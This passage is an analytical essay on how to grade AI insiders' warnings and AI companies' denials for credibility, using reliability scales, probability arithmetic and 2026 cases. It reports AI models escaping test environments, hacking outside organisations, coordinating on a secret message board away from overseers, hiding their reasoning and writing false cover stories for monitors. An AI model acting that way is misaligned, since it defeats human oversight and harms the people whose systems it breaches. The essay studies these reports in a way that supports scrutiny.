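These figures are hard to apply to AI insiders. Many hotline reports concern ordinary workplace disputes, and the employer decides which ones count as substantiated. An unsubstantiated report may be true but hard to prove. Anonymous reports may be substantiated less often partly because investigators can't always ask the reporter further questions.

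A substantiation rate also depends on how common the reported problems are. Suppose 40% of hotline reports are true, and the problems they describe had a 20% chance of being real before anyone reported them. The odds rose from 1/4 to 2/3, so the average report had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. If an equally good source reports something that had only a 2% chance of being true, such as a company hiding a dangerous test result, the probability rises only to about 5%. A reader who applied the hotline's 40% to that report would overestimate the probability about eightfold.

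## What credibility grade would the insider's claims get?

The claims in a single insider's statement can deserve anything from a 1 to a 6, and some shouldn't get a number, so a grader has to split the statement into individual claims first.

### Splitting a statement into reports

Most of what AI insiders say falls into five kinds. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could confirm it | Does the number fit? |
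|---|---|---|---|
| Event witnessed | "The model got out of its test environment on Tuesday" | Logs, other witnesses | Yes |
| Contents of a document | "The calendar allows two weeks for the test" | The calendar, or someone else who has read it | Yes |
| What colleagues believe | "Most of my team think the model is dangerous" | The colleagues, or their messages | Yes |
| Judgment of conduct | "Managers were reckless" | No observation on its own | Only for the facts behind it |
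| Forecast | "The next model will escape too" | Nothing until the time comes | No |

The credibility number works for the first three claims because they concern things that already exist and that someone else could have seen. But a grader has to be exact about what the evidence confirms. An internal memo can confirm that a manager called a model safe without confirming that it is safe. Colleagues can confirm that they are worried, whether or not they have good reason to be.

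One sentence often mixes several kinds of claim. Suppose an engineer says, "Managers recklessly cut the test to two weeks, and someone will get hurt." If a calendar confirms the two weeks and the grader gives the whole sentence a 1, readers will think the recklessness and the injury are confirmed too.

### Judgments and forecasts

A judgment depends on a standard as well as on facts, so two people could agree on everything that happened during a two-week test and still disagree about whether it was reckless. The grader can ask which standard and facts the insider's judgment rests on, and then grade the facts. If the company's published policy promised six weeks of testing, "the company broke its own policy" is a report that can earn a 1, and readers can decide how bad the breach was.

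A forecast can't earn a 1 until the event has happened, by which time it is no longer useful as a warning. The scale's labels don't suit forecasts either. "Probably true" is an odd description of a forecast that gives an event a 10% chance, since the forecaster thinks the event probably won't happen.

It is more useful to ask whether the insider has named a specific event, a date and a probability, and how their earlier forecasts turned out. If a forecaster is good, about one in ten of the events they gave a 10% chance should have happened. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself out of control. That forecast failed, which is a reason to doubt the engineer's next one, but one recalled case is little evidence about insiders in general.

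A forecaster's record is of little help in grading claims about human extinction. Suppose one researcher gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. Their probabilities of survival are then 90% and 99%, so if humanity survives, the result favours the second researcher by only 1.1 to 1. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. A grader could learn much more from forecasts of smaller events, such as whether a model will escape from a sealed test within a year.

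*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the view that experts overestimate risks from their own field and that forecasts quickly become less accurate over longer periods. This loss of accuracy is a good reason to distrust a ten-year figure and an equally good reason to distrust a confident forecast that nothing will go wrong. The post also mentions critics who point out that the base rate of human extinction is zero, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because no human could have observed any other rate.

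### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The table lists the thread's main claims and gives each one a number where the scale fits. It leaves out his appeal to other researchers because that isn't a claim.

| Claim, condensed | Kind | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| He resigned from Anthropic | Event | 1 | Colleagues who would have known otherwise replied to the news in public |
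| He spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Event | 2 | Plausible and consistent, but the dates come from him |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgment | None | He names no standard and no particular act |
| Both are racing to build AI that improves itself | Event, partly judgment | 2 | It fits what senior staff have written, though "racing" is partly a criticism |
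| Progress is not slowing | Event | 2 | Readers can check this for released models but not for unreleased ones |
| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" | Forecast | None | "Soon" has no date, and no test could cover "anything" |
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Colleagues' belief | 1 for some senior staff, 3 for AI developers in general | Named colleagues agreed, but they can't speak for the whole industry |
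| Executives express more fear in private than in the press | Event | 3 | He names nobody, and some executives express fear openly |
| Many at OpenAI haven't taken the stakes to heart | Colleagues' belief | 3 | He worked there, but some OpenAI staff have publicly asked for a slowdown |
| Anthropic's staff race because they expect rivals to be less responsible | Colleagues' belief | 1 for some staff | A colleague gave the same reason |
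| Stopping a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models | Forecast and recommendation | None | It depends on what governments and companies do next |

The scale therefore can't grade his most serious accusation, that neither company is acting responsibly. In an interview in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. So in Anthropic's case, the accusation seems to rest on his view of the race and a forecast of where it leads, not on a breach he witnessed. The interview doesn't make clear what he saw at OpenAI, where he had worked for much longer.

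*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) criticizes Coxon for being vague and offering no emails, screenshots or specific examples. It quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed no private information about their practices. The criticism is fair for Coxon's accusation of irresponsibility, but much less fair for his claim about what AI developers believe, because the developers could confirm that themselves, and some did within a day. A confidentiality agreement might explain why he gave so few details, but his claims would still lack them.

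The distinction affects how far the claims can be investigated. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. Coxon's thread described few events that an investigator could check.

Coxon did describe one thing he had seen at work, that AI models recognize when someone is testing them. He told Axios that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". An investigator could check this claim against the models' written reasoning, so it is better suited to a numerical credibility grade than anything in the thread about responsibility.

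### What his colleagues' agreement confirms

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

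Hubinger is the best source on his own beliefs, and colleagues supported his use of "we". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The claim that some senior Anthropic researchers hold this belief therefore deserves a 1.

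The statements agree less closely on timing. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs until 2036. Someone could put the risk at 10% by 2036 and only 1% by 2030. Marks was closer to Coxon's timing when he wrote that extinction could happen "in the next few years", but he gave no probability.

None of this confirms that the belief is true. These researchers know one another, read much of the same work and see many of the same test results. Their belief is strong evidence of danger only if they would be much less likely to hold it in a world where the danger was small. That is doubtful for safety staff, many of whom chose the job because they were already worried. Marks wrote that he works at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely.

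A grader could ask each researcher when they formed their estimate and what has changed it since. If one answered, "I thought it was 3% until I saw last month's tests," the grader should look at those tests. If the researcher gave the same figure before joining the company, the estimate doesn't depend on inside information, and outsiders can assess the published arguments for it.

Staff opinion can be weak evidence even on narrower questions. In February 2026, Anthropic supported a risk report with a survey of its employees' use of AI models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

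The Axios newsletter *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but said it would be reckless not to take them seriously, since the insiders see models that the public can't. Insiders do know more than outsiders. But outsiders could validate only that the insiders are afraid, which is not the part of the warnings that frightened the public.

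Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is more useful to a grader than his 10%. It describes the present state of work he leads, and it doesn't flatter his employer. Marks wrote that developers have methods that can nudge AI towards better behaviour but "nothing that can robustly align them". He added that, insofar as there is a plan, it is for AI systems to become good enough at alignment to align their successors. The two statements differ mainly in whether that hope counts as a plan. Together they justify a 1 for the narrower claim that the company's own specialists don't think they have a good enough method.

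Other people's probabilities can look more alike than they are. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction beside a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which could include many disasters that people would survive. Axios adds that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A grader should record these as forecasts of different events, not as several measurements of one quantity.

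Two critics disputed the warning without contradicting the report that Anthropic's researchers are afraid. The AI researcher Gary Marcus disagreed with the researchers' forecast, saying that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" while his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

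The attention Coxon received adds nothing to his credibility. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Lichtenberg counts 6.1 million for a nearly identical warning that Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True and false claims can spread equally easily this way.

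Records can also make a warning look like evidence. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that listed the resignation itself under *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Someone who later counted the monitor's entries to see whether AI was becoming more dangerous would be counting Coxon's opinion as evidence that the opinion was right.

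### Two dozen sources on unreleased models

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. They also said the models had been "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". The two claims need separate credibility grades because the sources support one much better than the other.

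Mills describes the sources as "familiar with the internal debates", which would make them well placed to report that their colleagues are worried. If readers trust that Axios spoke to the people it describes, the claim that some employees at both companies are worried deserves a 1. It doesn't matter much if the sources have influenced one another, because an employee who becomes worried after talking to a friend is still worried.

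"Many employees" is harder to confirm. Suppose the two companies have 10,000 employees between them. A reporter could find 25 worried sources whether 5,000 employees were worried or only 500. Employees who think the models are fine also have less reason to call a reporter. "Many" therefore gets a 2, and a careful anonymous survey of the staff could improve that grade.

The credibility of the claim that the models are hard to control depends heavily on where each source got the information. Suppose that of 25 sources, two ran a test, five read the results and 18 heard about it in meetings. All 25 might be honest, but they would be describing one test. Sources from a second company help if its staff tested a different model. But researchers at the two companies know each other and sometimes change employers, as Coxon did, so sources at one company could easily be repeating gossip about a test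 at the other.

Even so, a 2 is reasonable for the claim that the models have been difficult to control, because it makes sense and fits several incidents that the companies have admitted. It shouldn't get a 1 until a grader knows that at least two people saw separate evidence. "If not impossible" shouldn't be graded, because it is a forecast that every future attempt at control will fail. The sources disagree about that forecast. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

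Mills's report also contains claims that need separate grades. One is that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones. This is true at least in mathematics, because one of them proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting any insider, so this claim gets a 1. But skill at mathematics doesn't show that a model is hard to control. The sources also said that some models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This is an observation that someone could check against transcripts, and for now it gets a 2. The employees' fear that executives will choose profits over safety is a forecast.

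### What better evidence would look like

Logs record what a model did, so they can correct impressions on both sides. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own test records. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, or about one in every 47,000 runs. An employee could therefore have said truthfully either that the company's models hack other companies or that they almost never do.

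The figure isn't a general rate of dangerous behaviour, since many of the runs may have given the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The earliest incidents were in April, but Anthropic found them only when it searched months later. CTech quotes the company's admission that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. So before July, the lack of insider reports about such incidents was poor evidence that none had happened.

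Test results could also help to distinguish a dangerous model from a badly built test. *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that experts blamed the break-ins on preventable weaknesses in the test environments. The companies had also deliberately relaxed the safeguards to see what the models could do. Suppose a model escaped in 50 of 1,000 trials. The insiders' claim would look exaggerated if the model escaped only once in another 1,000 trials with normal safeguards and a better environment, but much stronger if it still escaped 40 times.

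Outside evaluators can supply observations that don't come from the companies' staff. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model during its tests. In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Both findings make the sources in November more believable but don't confirm what they said, because the models the sources described may well have been newer.

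Evaluators also depend on what a company lets them see. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI excluded earlier escape attempts from the investigation and did not give the researchers access to the internal model largely responsible for the attack. A grader who cites the researchers' findings should mention these limits.

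METR isn't a complete outsider socially either, since it grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But people from the same circle can provide independent evidence if they run their own tests and would publish an unwelcome result. The organisations the models attacked are further removed from that circle. CTech reports that Modal, a New York company, publicly confirmed that the OpenAI incident had affected its systems.

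### Warnings about something new

An accurate warning can get a poor credibility grade just because nothing like it has happened before. Under NATO's 2003 wording, a report that contradicts a target's known pattern of behavior gets a 5, and one that offers "no basis for comparison" with known behavior gets a 6.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had warned in June 2026 that the company's agents would organise themselves on a secret message board and break into another company. A grader who knew of nothing similar would have given the warning a 6, or a 5 if they thought that models reliably stayed inside their test environments. It happened in July, and Axios reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. An engineer who gave the same warning about another company's agents in August would probably have got a 2, with no better evidence than in June. Cuban refugees' reports of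 missiles in 1962 were also judged by what the people assessing them already believed.

There are good reasons for the rule. Most reports that break a well-established pattern are wrong, because a pattern becomes established by holding most of the time. If a service received 1,000 such reports and 20 were true, a grader who marked them all "improbable" would be right 980 times. Giving strange reports the benefit of the doubt would also reward people like Curveball, who can always invent something new. And a reader who ignores a report graded 6 has misread the scale, since a 6 means only that the report's truth cannot be judged.

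The defence is weaker for AI than for most military subjects. An army's habits may stay the same for years, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. The behaviour of last year's models is therefore a poor reason to give a 5 to a claim about this year's. The 20 true reports may also matter more than the other 980 combined, and a credibility grade doesn't measure importance.

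One repair is to reserve 5 for claims that other evidence about the same event contradicts. If an engineer says that a model escaped on Tuesday and complete logs show that it didn't, the claim gets a 5. If she describes a kind of escape that nobody has seen before, and nobody has checked the logs, it gets a 6. The grader should add a short explanation, such as "6, new kind of event, logs not checked". However, this repair gives some absurd stories the same grade as serious warnings, so the reader has to rely on the note to tell them apart.

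A grader could also record how much harm would follow if the claim were true, separately from how likely it is. An editor could then check an alarming claim graded 6 before a trivial one graded 2. Insiders and graders would be tempted to call everything urgent, so "urgent" would need a definition, such as "people outside the company could be harmed within a month".

The grader can also write down what other evidence should be visible if the new claim is true, and set a date to look for it. For the June warning, this evidence might have been messages between agents that were supposed to be working separately, or unexplained connections from a test environment to the internet. If someone with access had found such messages in the logs, the number could have risen before the agents reached Hugging Face. A thorough search that found nothing would have given the grader a better reason for doubt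 than the claim's novelty.

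## How should the company's denial be graded?

A company's denial is a report from another source, so it gets its own letter and number. It should usually lower belief in the insider's claim only a little, but a lot when the company denies the exact fact in dispute and would have been unlikely to deny it if it were true.

### The company as a source

The best reason to believe a company's denial is that the company can see more of the evidence than an insider can. An engineer who says that managers cut a safety test from six weeks to two may have seen only one version of the calendar, while the company has every version, the test logs and the managers' emails. It may know that another team ran the missing four weeks of tests, in which case the engineer is honest but wrong.

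Lying can also hurt a company badly. Investors can sue over false statements that affect the share price, and regulators can open investigations. The company will deal with the same reporters and officials next year, so it has a reputation to protect.

But the company also gains from reassuring people, which protects its sales and share price and makes new regulation less likely. It controls most of the evidence, so it can release only the records that help its case. It may also limit who can contradict it, as OpenAI did with its exit agreements.

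The company's access is also less useful than it seems, because its knowledge is spread among thousands of people. The spokesperson who writes the denial may have asked only one manager, possibly the one the engineer accused. A grader should ask who checked the records before the company replied.

### What each kind of statement commits the company to

Some official statements would be easy to prove false, and others say so little that nothing could disprove them. The table gives invented replies to the engineer's claim about the test.

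| Kind of statement | Example | What would prove it false | Usual effect on belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat denial of a specific fact | "The test ran for six weeks" | The calendar or logs | Lowers it, sometimes a lot |
| Denial of a claim nobody made | "We have never launched a model without testing it" | A launch with no test at all | Little, and may raise it |
| General reassurance | "Safety is our highest priority" | Nothing definite | Almost none |
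| Silence | No reply to the reporter | Nothing | Depends on whether the company usually replies |
| Partial confirmation | "We shortened the test because we automated part of it" | Logs that show no automation | Confirms the length but disputes the motive |
| Admission against interest | "We cut the test, and we shouldn't have" | Logs that show a full test | Raises it a lot |
| Audited or legally binding disclosure | A securities filing that gives the test's length | An auditor's or court's check of the records | Large in whichever direction the disclosure points |

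A partial confirmation is easy to mistake for a denial, because the company will probably present it as one. In the table's example, the company has confirmed from its own records that the test was short. That part of the engineer's claim should be graded 1, while the part about the managers' motive is still in dispute.

Silence is harder to interpret, especially when nobody has asked a question. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. Its silence during those months was not evidence that its agents were behaving well.

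Admissions deserve more weight than denials because companies rarely invent facts that embarrass them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous uses of its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and revised one of its past risk ratings for the worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz was grateful that the company revealed alarming facts it didn't have to disclose, though he said his gratitude assumed it hadn't left out the worst ones.

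Some apparent admissions serve the company's interests, however. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls AI companies "flawed messengers" about danger because critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing or of seeking regulations that suit them. A company that calls its model frighteningly powerful could be advertising it, but this is much less likely when a company admits that its safety filter had a hole in it for eleven months.

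### How far a denial should lower belief

After hearing the engineer, the reader in the earlier example thinks there is a 47% chance that managers cut the test, which is odds of 8/9. The company then denies that they did. Suppose the company would deny this 95% of the time if the claim were false and 70% of the time if it were true. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives about 0.66, so the probability falls only to about 40%.

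If the company would deny a true claim only 10% of the time, the ratio is about 0.11 and the probability falls to about 9%. The table shows how the result depends on the company's willingness to deny true claims, and what to conclude if the company doesn't deny a claim when a reporter asks about it.

| Chance the company would deny the claim if it were true | Probability of the claim after a denial | Probability after no denial |
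|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47% | 47% |
| 70% | 40% | 84% |
| 40% | 27% | 91% |
| 10% | 9% | 94% |

The last column is high because this company denies nearly every false accusation, so a missing denial suggests the accusation is true. Silence is weaker evidence when a company has a policy of not commenting, as many do. If a company denies only 25% of false claims and 20% of true ones, its silence raises the probability that a claim is true only from 47% to 49%.

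An evasive denial can be evidence that an insider's claim is true. Suppose that when the claim is false, the company denies the specific fact 60% of the time and evades by denying something nobody claimed 20% of the time. When the claim is true, it risks the specific denial only 10% of the time and gives the evasive one 50% of the time. An evasive denial is then 2.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the claim's probability from 47% to 69%. The effect is probably weaker in practice, since lawyers often recommend vague wording even when the accusation is false.

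A company is less willing to deny a true claim when someone else could show that the denial is false. If a regulator already holds the calendar, or an executive has to sign the denial under oath, the chance that the company would deny a true claim may be about 10%. The chance is closer to 70% when a spokesperson emails a denial about records that nobody else will ever see. Even a specific denial can be wrong, and Microsoft has reversed one.

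These percentages are guesses, and past denials don't help much to improve them. Reporters mostly investigate denials they already doubt, so a list of denials exposed as false would make companies look worse than they are, just as lists of famous whistleblowers make insiders look better than they are.

### What Anthropic told the public about its research speed

Anthropic's August report also shows how an official statement can be defensible and still mislead. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold for dangerous acceleration.

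METR also read a private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

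METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public statement matched the company's central estimate, so it wasn't a lie, but it left out the company's uncertainty. Suppose Anthropic's staff privately thought there was a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. Someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" might have put that chance at 5%.

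#### How METR got access

METR had unusually good access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models.

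METR estimated that by October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators said a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Their analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

This doesn't directly contradict what Anthropic told the public in August. It concerns a later date, and it compares two periods, while Anthropic had compared research with and without AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is still below two. Anthropic's private version of the August report is better evidence that the public one was misleading.

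An insider and a company can seem to contradict each other when they are measuring different things. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic had also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from that figure that coding agents had more than doubled the typical researcher's output, although some of his colleagues disagreed. An employee who told a reporter "we're 12 times faster" and a spokesperson who replied "less than twice" could both be honest, because staff may finish their own tasks quickly and then wait days for a training run.

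#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow progress down, and thinks METR was hinting that its full case was stronger than the public one.

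Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, but a grader can learn little from it, because a company that wanted to hide bad news would probably give the same one. It is more significant that Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that made its August report look bad.

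Readers still have to trust METR about evidence they can't see. METR's judgment is independent, but most of its data came from Anthropic, so any errors in the company's records would affect METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's own.

An earlier review had weaker protection. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a veto matters even if it has never been known to be used, because readers might never hear of a blocked review.

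#### Anthropic's letter

Unlike most insiders, Anthropic has a record, so it doesn't get an F. METR has checked Anthropic's reports on automated research twice. In February 2026, the company concluded that the risk was very low, and METR agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report. METR found that the report's own evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In August, the company was again right that the risk was low, but it understated the acceleration.

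Both errors seem to have made AI look less able to speed up research than the evidence suggested. That could be bias, but two errors would both be reassuring a quarter of the time by chance. Anthropic's reports on this subject seem to deserve a C, since they contain valid information but leave real doubt. Its reports on other subjects, such as security incidents, need separate letter grades, and so do other companies.

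Because F isn't a rank below C, comparing letters can't settle whether to believe Anthropic or a first-time whistleblower.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the public, an American company has to file a registration statement called a Form S-1. Investors can sue if it contains a false statement about an important fact or misleads them by leaving one out. A company therefore risks more by making a false statement in an S-1 than in a blog post or a spokesperson's email.

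Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2, three days before METR published its findings. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the company as telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

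In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Within the previous three months, it had told the public that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. The amendment came five days after METR's report, but the timing alone doesn't show that METR's findings caused it.

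The amendment doesn't settle every claim an insider might have made. If an insider had claimed in October that Anthropic met its own threshold, that claim would now get a 1, because the company has confirmed it. A claim that month that progress had already doubled would get a 2. It fits METR's estimate, but the company avoided confirming it, and METR's evidence came mostly from the company.

Companies also write these documents with mixed motives. They often list every danger their lawyers can think of, because a warning makes it harder for investors to sue later, but they also want to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the original filing downplayed the dangers of AI considerably. He also described AI that improves itself as the core of the company's business plan, so some investors may have read the acceleration as good news. A grader should therefore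 treat the November 10 statement as strong evidence because an error would have been legally risky, not because the statement was embarrassing.

### The dispute over Dario Amodei's views

On November 25, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding a view that an Axios story had linked to him. The story, Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, ran under the headline "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". It cited people familiar with internal discussions, who said that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. It also quoted Amodei's past remarks, including his statement to the *New York Times* in February that where lives are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

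A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Both points may be true, but neither contradicts the claim about employees. A company can train today's model to accept oversight while some of its staff expect to trust a much better one later.

Amodei's own reply was stronger. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion "absurd". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car. He also pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to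 AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his previous remarks on the topic, presumably the ones Axios had quoted.

The dispute involves at least three claims, and the denial affects them differently:

- **Some employees favour handing over authority.** Amodei's denial concerned his own beliefs, so this claim keeps the 2 it would have had without the denial. Dean Ball, who works for the rival company OpenAI, told Mills that the view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't confirm it. Mills also called the view "common" inside Anthropic, and that deserves only a 3, because she gave no indication of how many employees hold it.
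- **Amodei wants AI to make some life-critical decisions.** He said so in a recorded interview, so this gets a 1. His reply is consistent with it, since he still thinks that more automation would save lives in many cases.
- **Amodei wants AI to govern society.** A 4 seems about right. He is the best source on his own beliefs, and he had earlier said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people make worse decisions. However, in a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding. That is closer to governing than to driving a car, although he suggested it only as a possibility and said the system could draw on human values.

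"Surrendering free will" is too vague to grade. Axios used the phrase in its headline, so Amodei was answering something it had published. But most of the story was about handing over "some decision-making power", which he partly supports.

He also had a strong interest in denying the story. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that the company had gone public the week before, and that its shares fell below their first-day price that Wednesday. This interest makes his denial weaker evidence, but an honest chief executive would have been just as eager to correct a false story.

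An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting. News outlets usually do this whether a story is right or wrong, so the statement deserves about as little weight as a company's routine denial. It would deserve more weight if Axios had gone back to its sources and published what they said.

### When a denial justifies a 5

Under the 2003 NATO wording, a claim gets a 5 if other information positively contradicts it. A company's denial contradicts the insider's claim in the ordinary sense, but if every denial justified a 5, any accusation would get the worst grade once the company issued a press release. If no denial ever justified a 5, an accusation could keep a 2 or 3 even when the company's records plainly disproved it.

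A claim should get a 5 because of a denial only if the denial addresses the exact fact claimed, comes from someone who could check it, and would have been unlikely if the claim were true. The denial that lowered the reader's estimate from 47% to 9% would qualify if it also met the first two conditions. The one that left the estimate at 40% would not, so the claim should keep its earlier number, with a note that the company denies it.

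The grader should judge the denial by how much it changed the claim's probability, not by the final probability. The weak denial would lower a claim's probability from 10% to about 8%, but that claim was already unlikely. Giving the claim a 5 because of the denial would credit the company with doubts the reader already had.

If the claim and the denial are exact opposites, their probabilities must add up to 100%. A grader who thinks the engineer's claim is 40% likely must think the denial is 60% likely, and can't mark both "probably true". If both seem likely, they are probably about different facts, such as the length of the test and the reason for shortening it.

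Records that someone outside the company has checked are the best support for a 5. If the company says only that the engineer is wrong, the entry might read "3; company denies; no records released". If an outside evaluator has examined the original logs and found six full weeks of testing, it could read "5; company denies; evaluator confirmed six weeks from the original logs".

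## What happened when disputed insider claims were later checked?

In the best-known disputes between AI companies and their insiders, later evidence has mostly supported the specific facts the insiders reported. It has rarely settled their broader accusations, such as those of recklessness or dishonesty.

A fair grade uses only what readers could have known when the claim appeared. Nearly all of these insiders started at F because they had no record. If evidence later confirms a claim, the grader should improve the claim's number but not the letter beside it. The success should count towards the letter on the insider's next report, because changing both grades on the first report would count the same confirmation twice.

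### OpenAI's exit agreements

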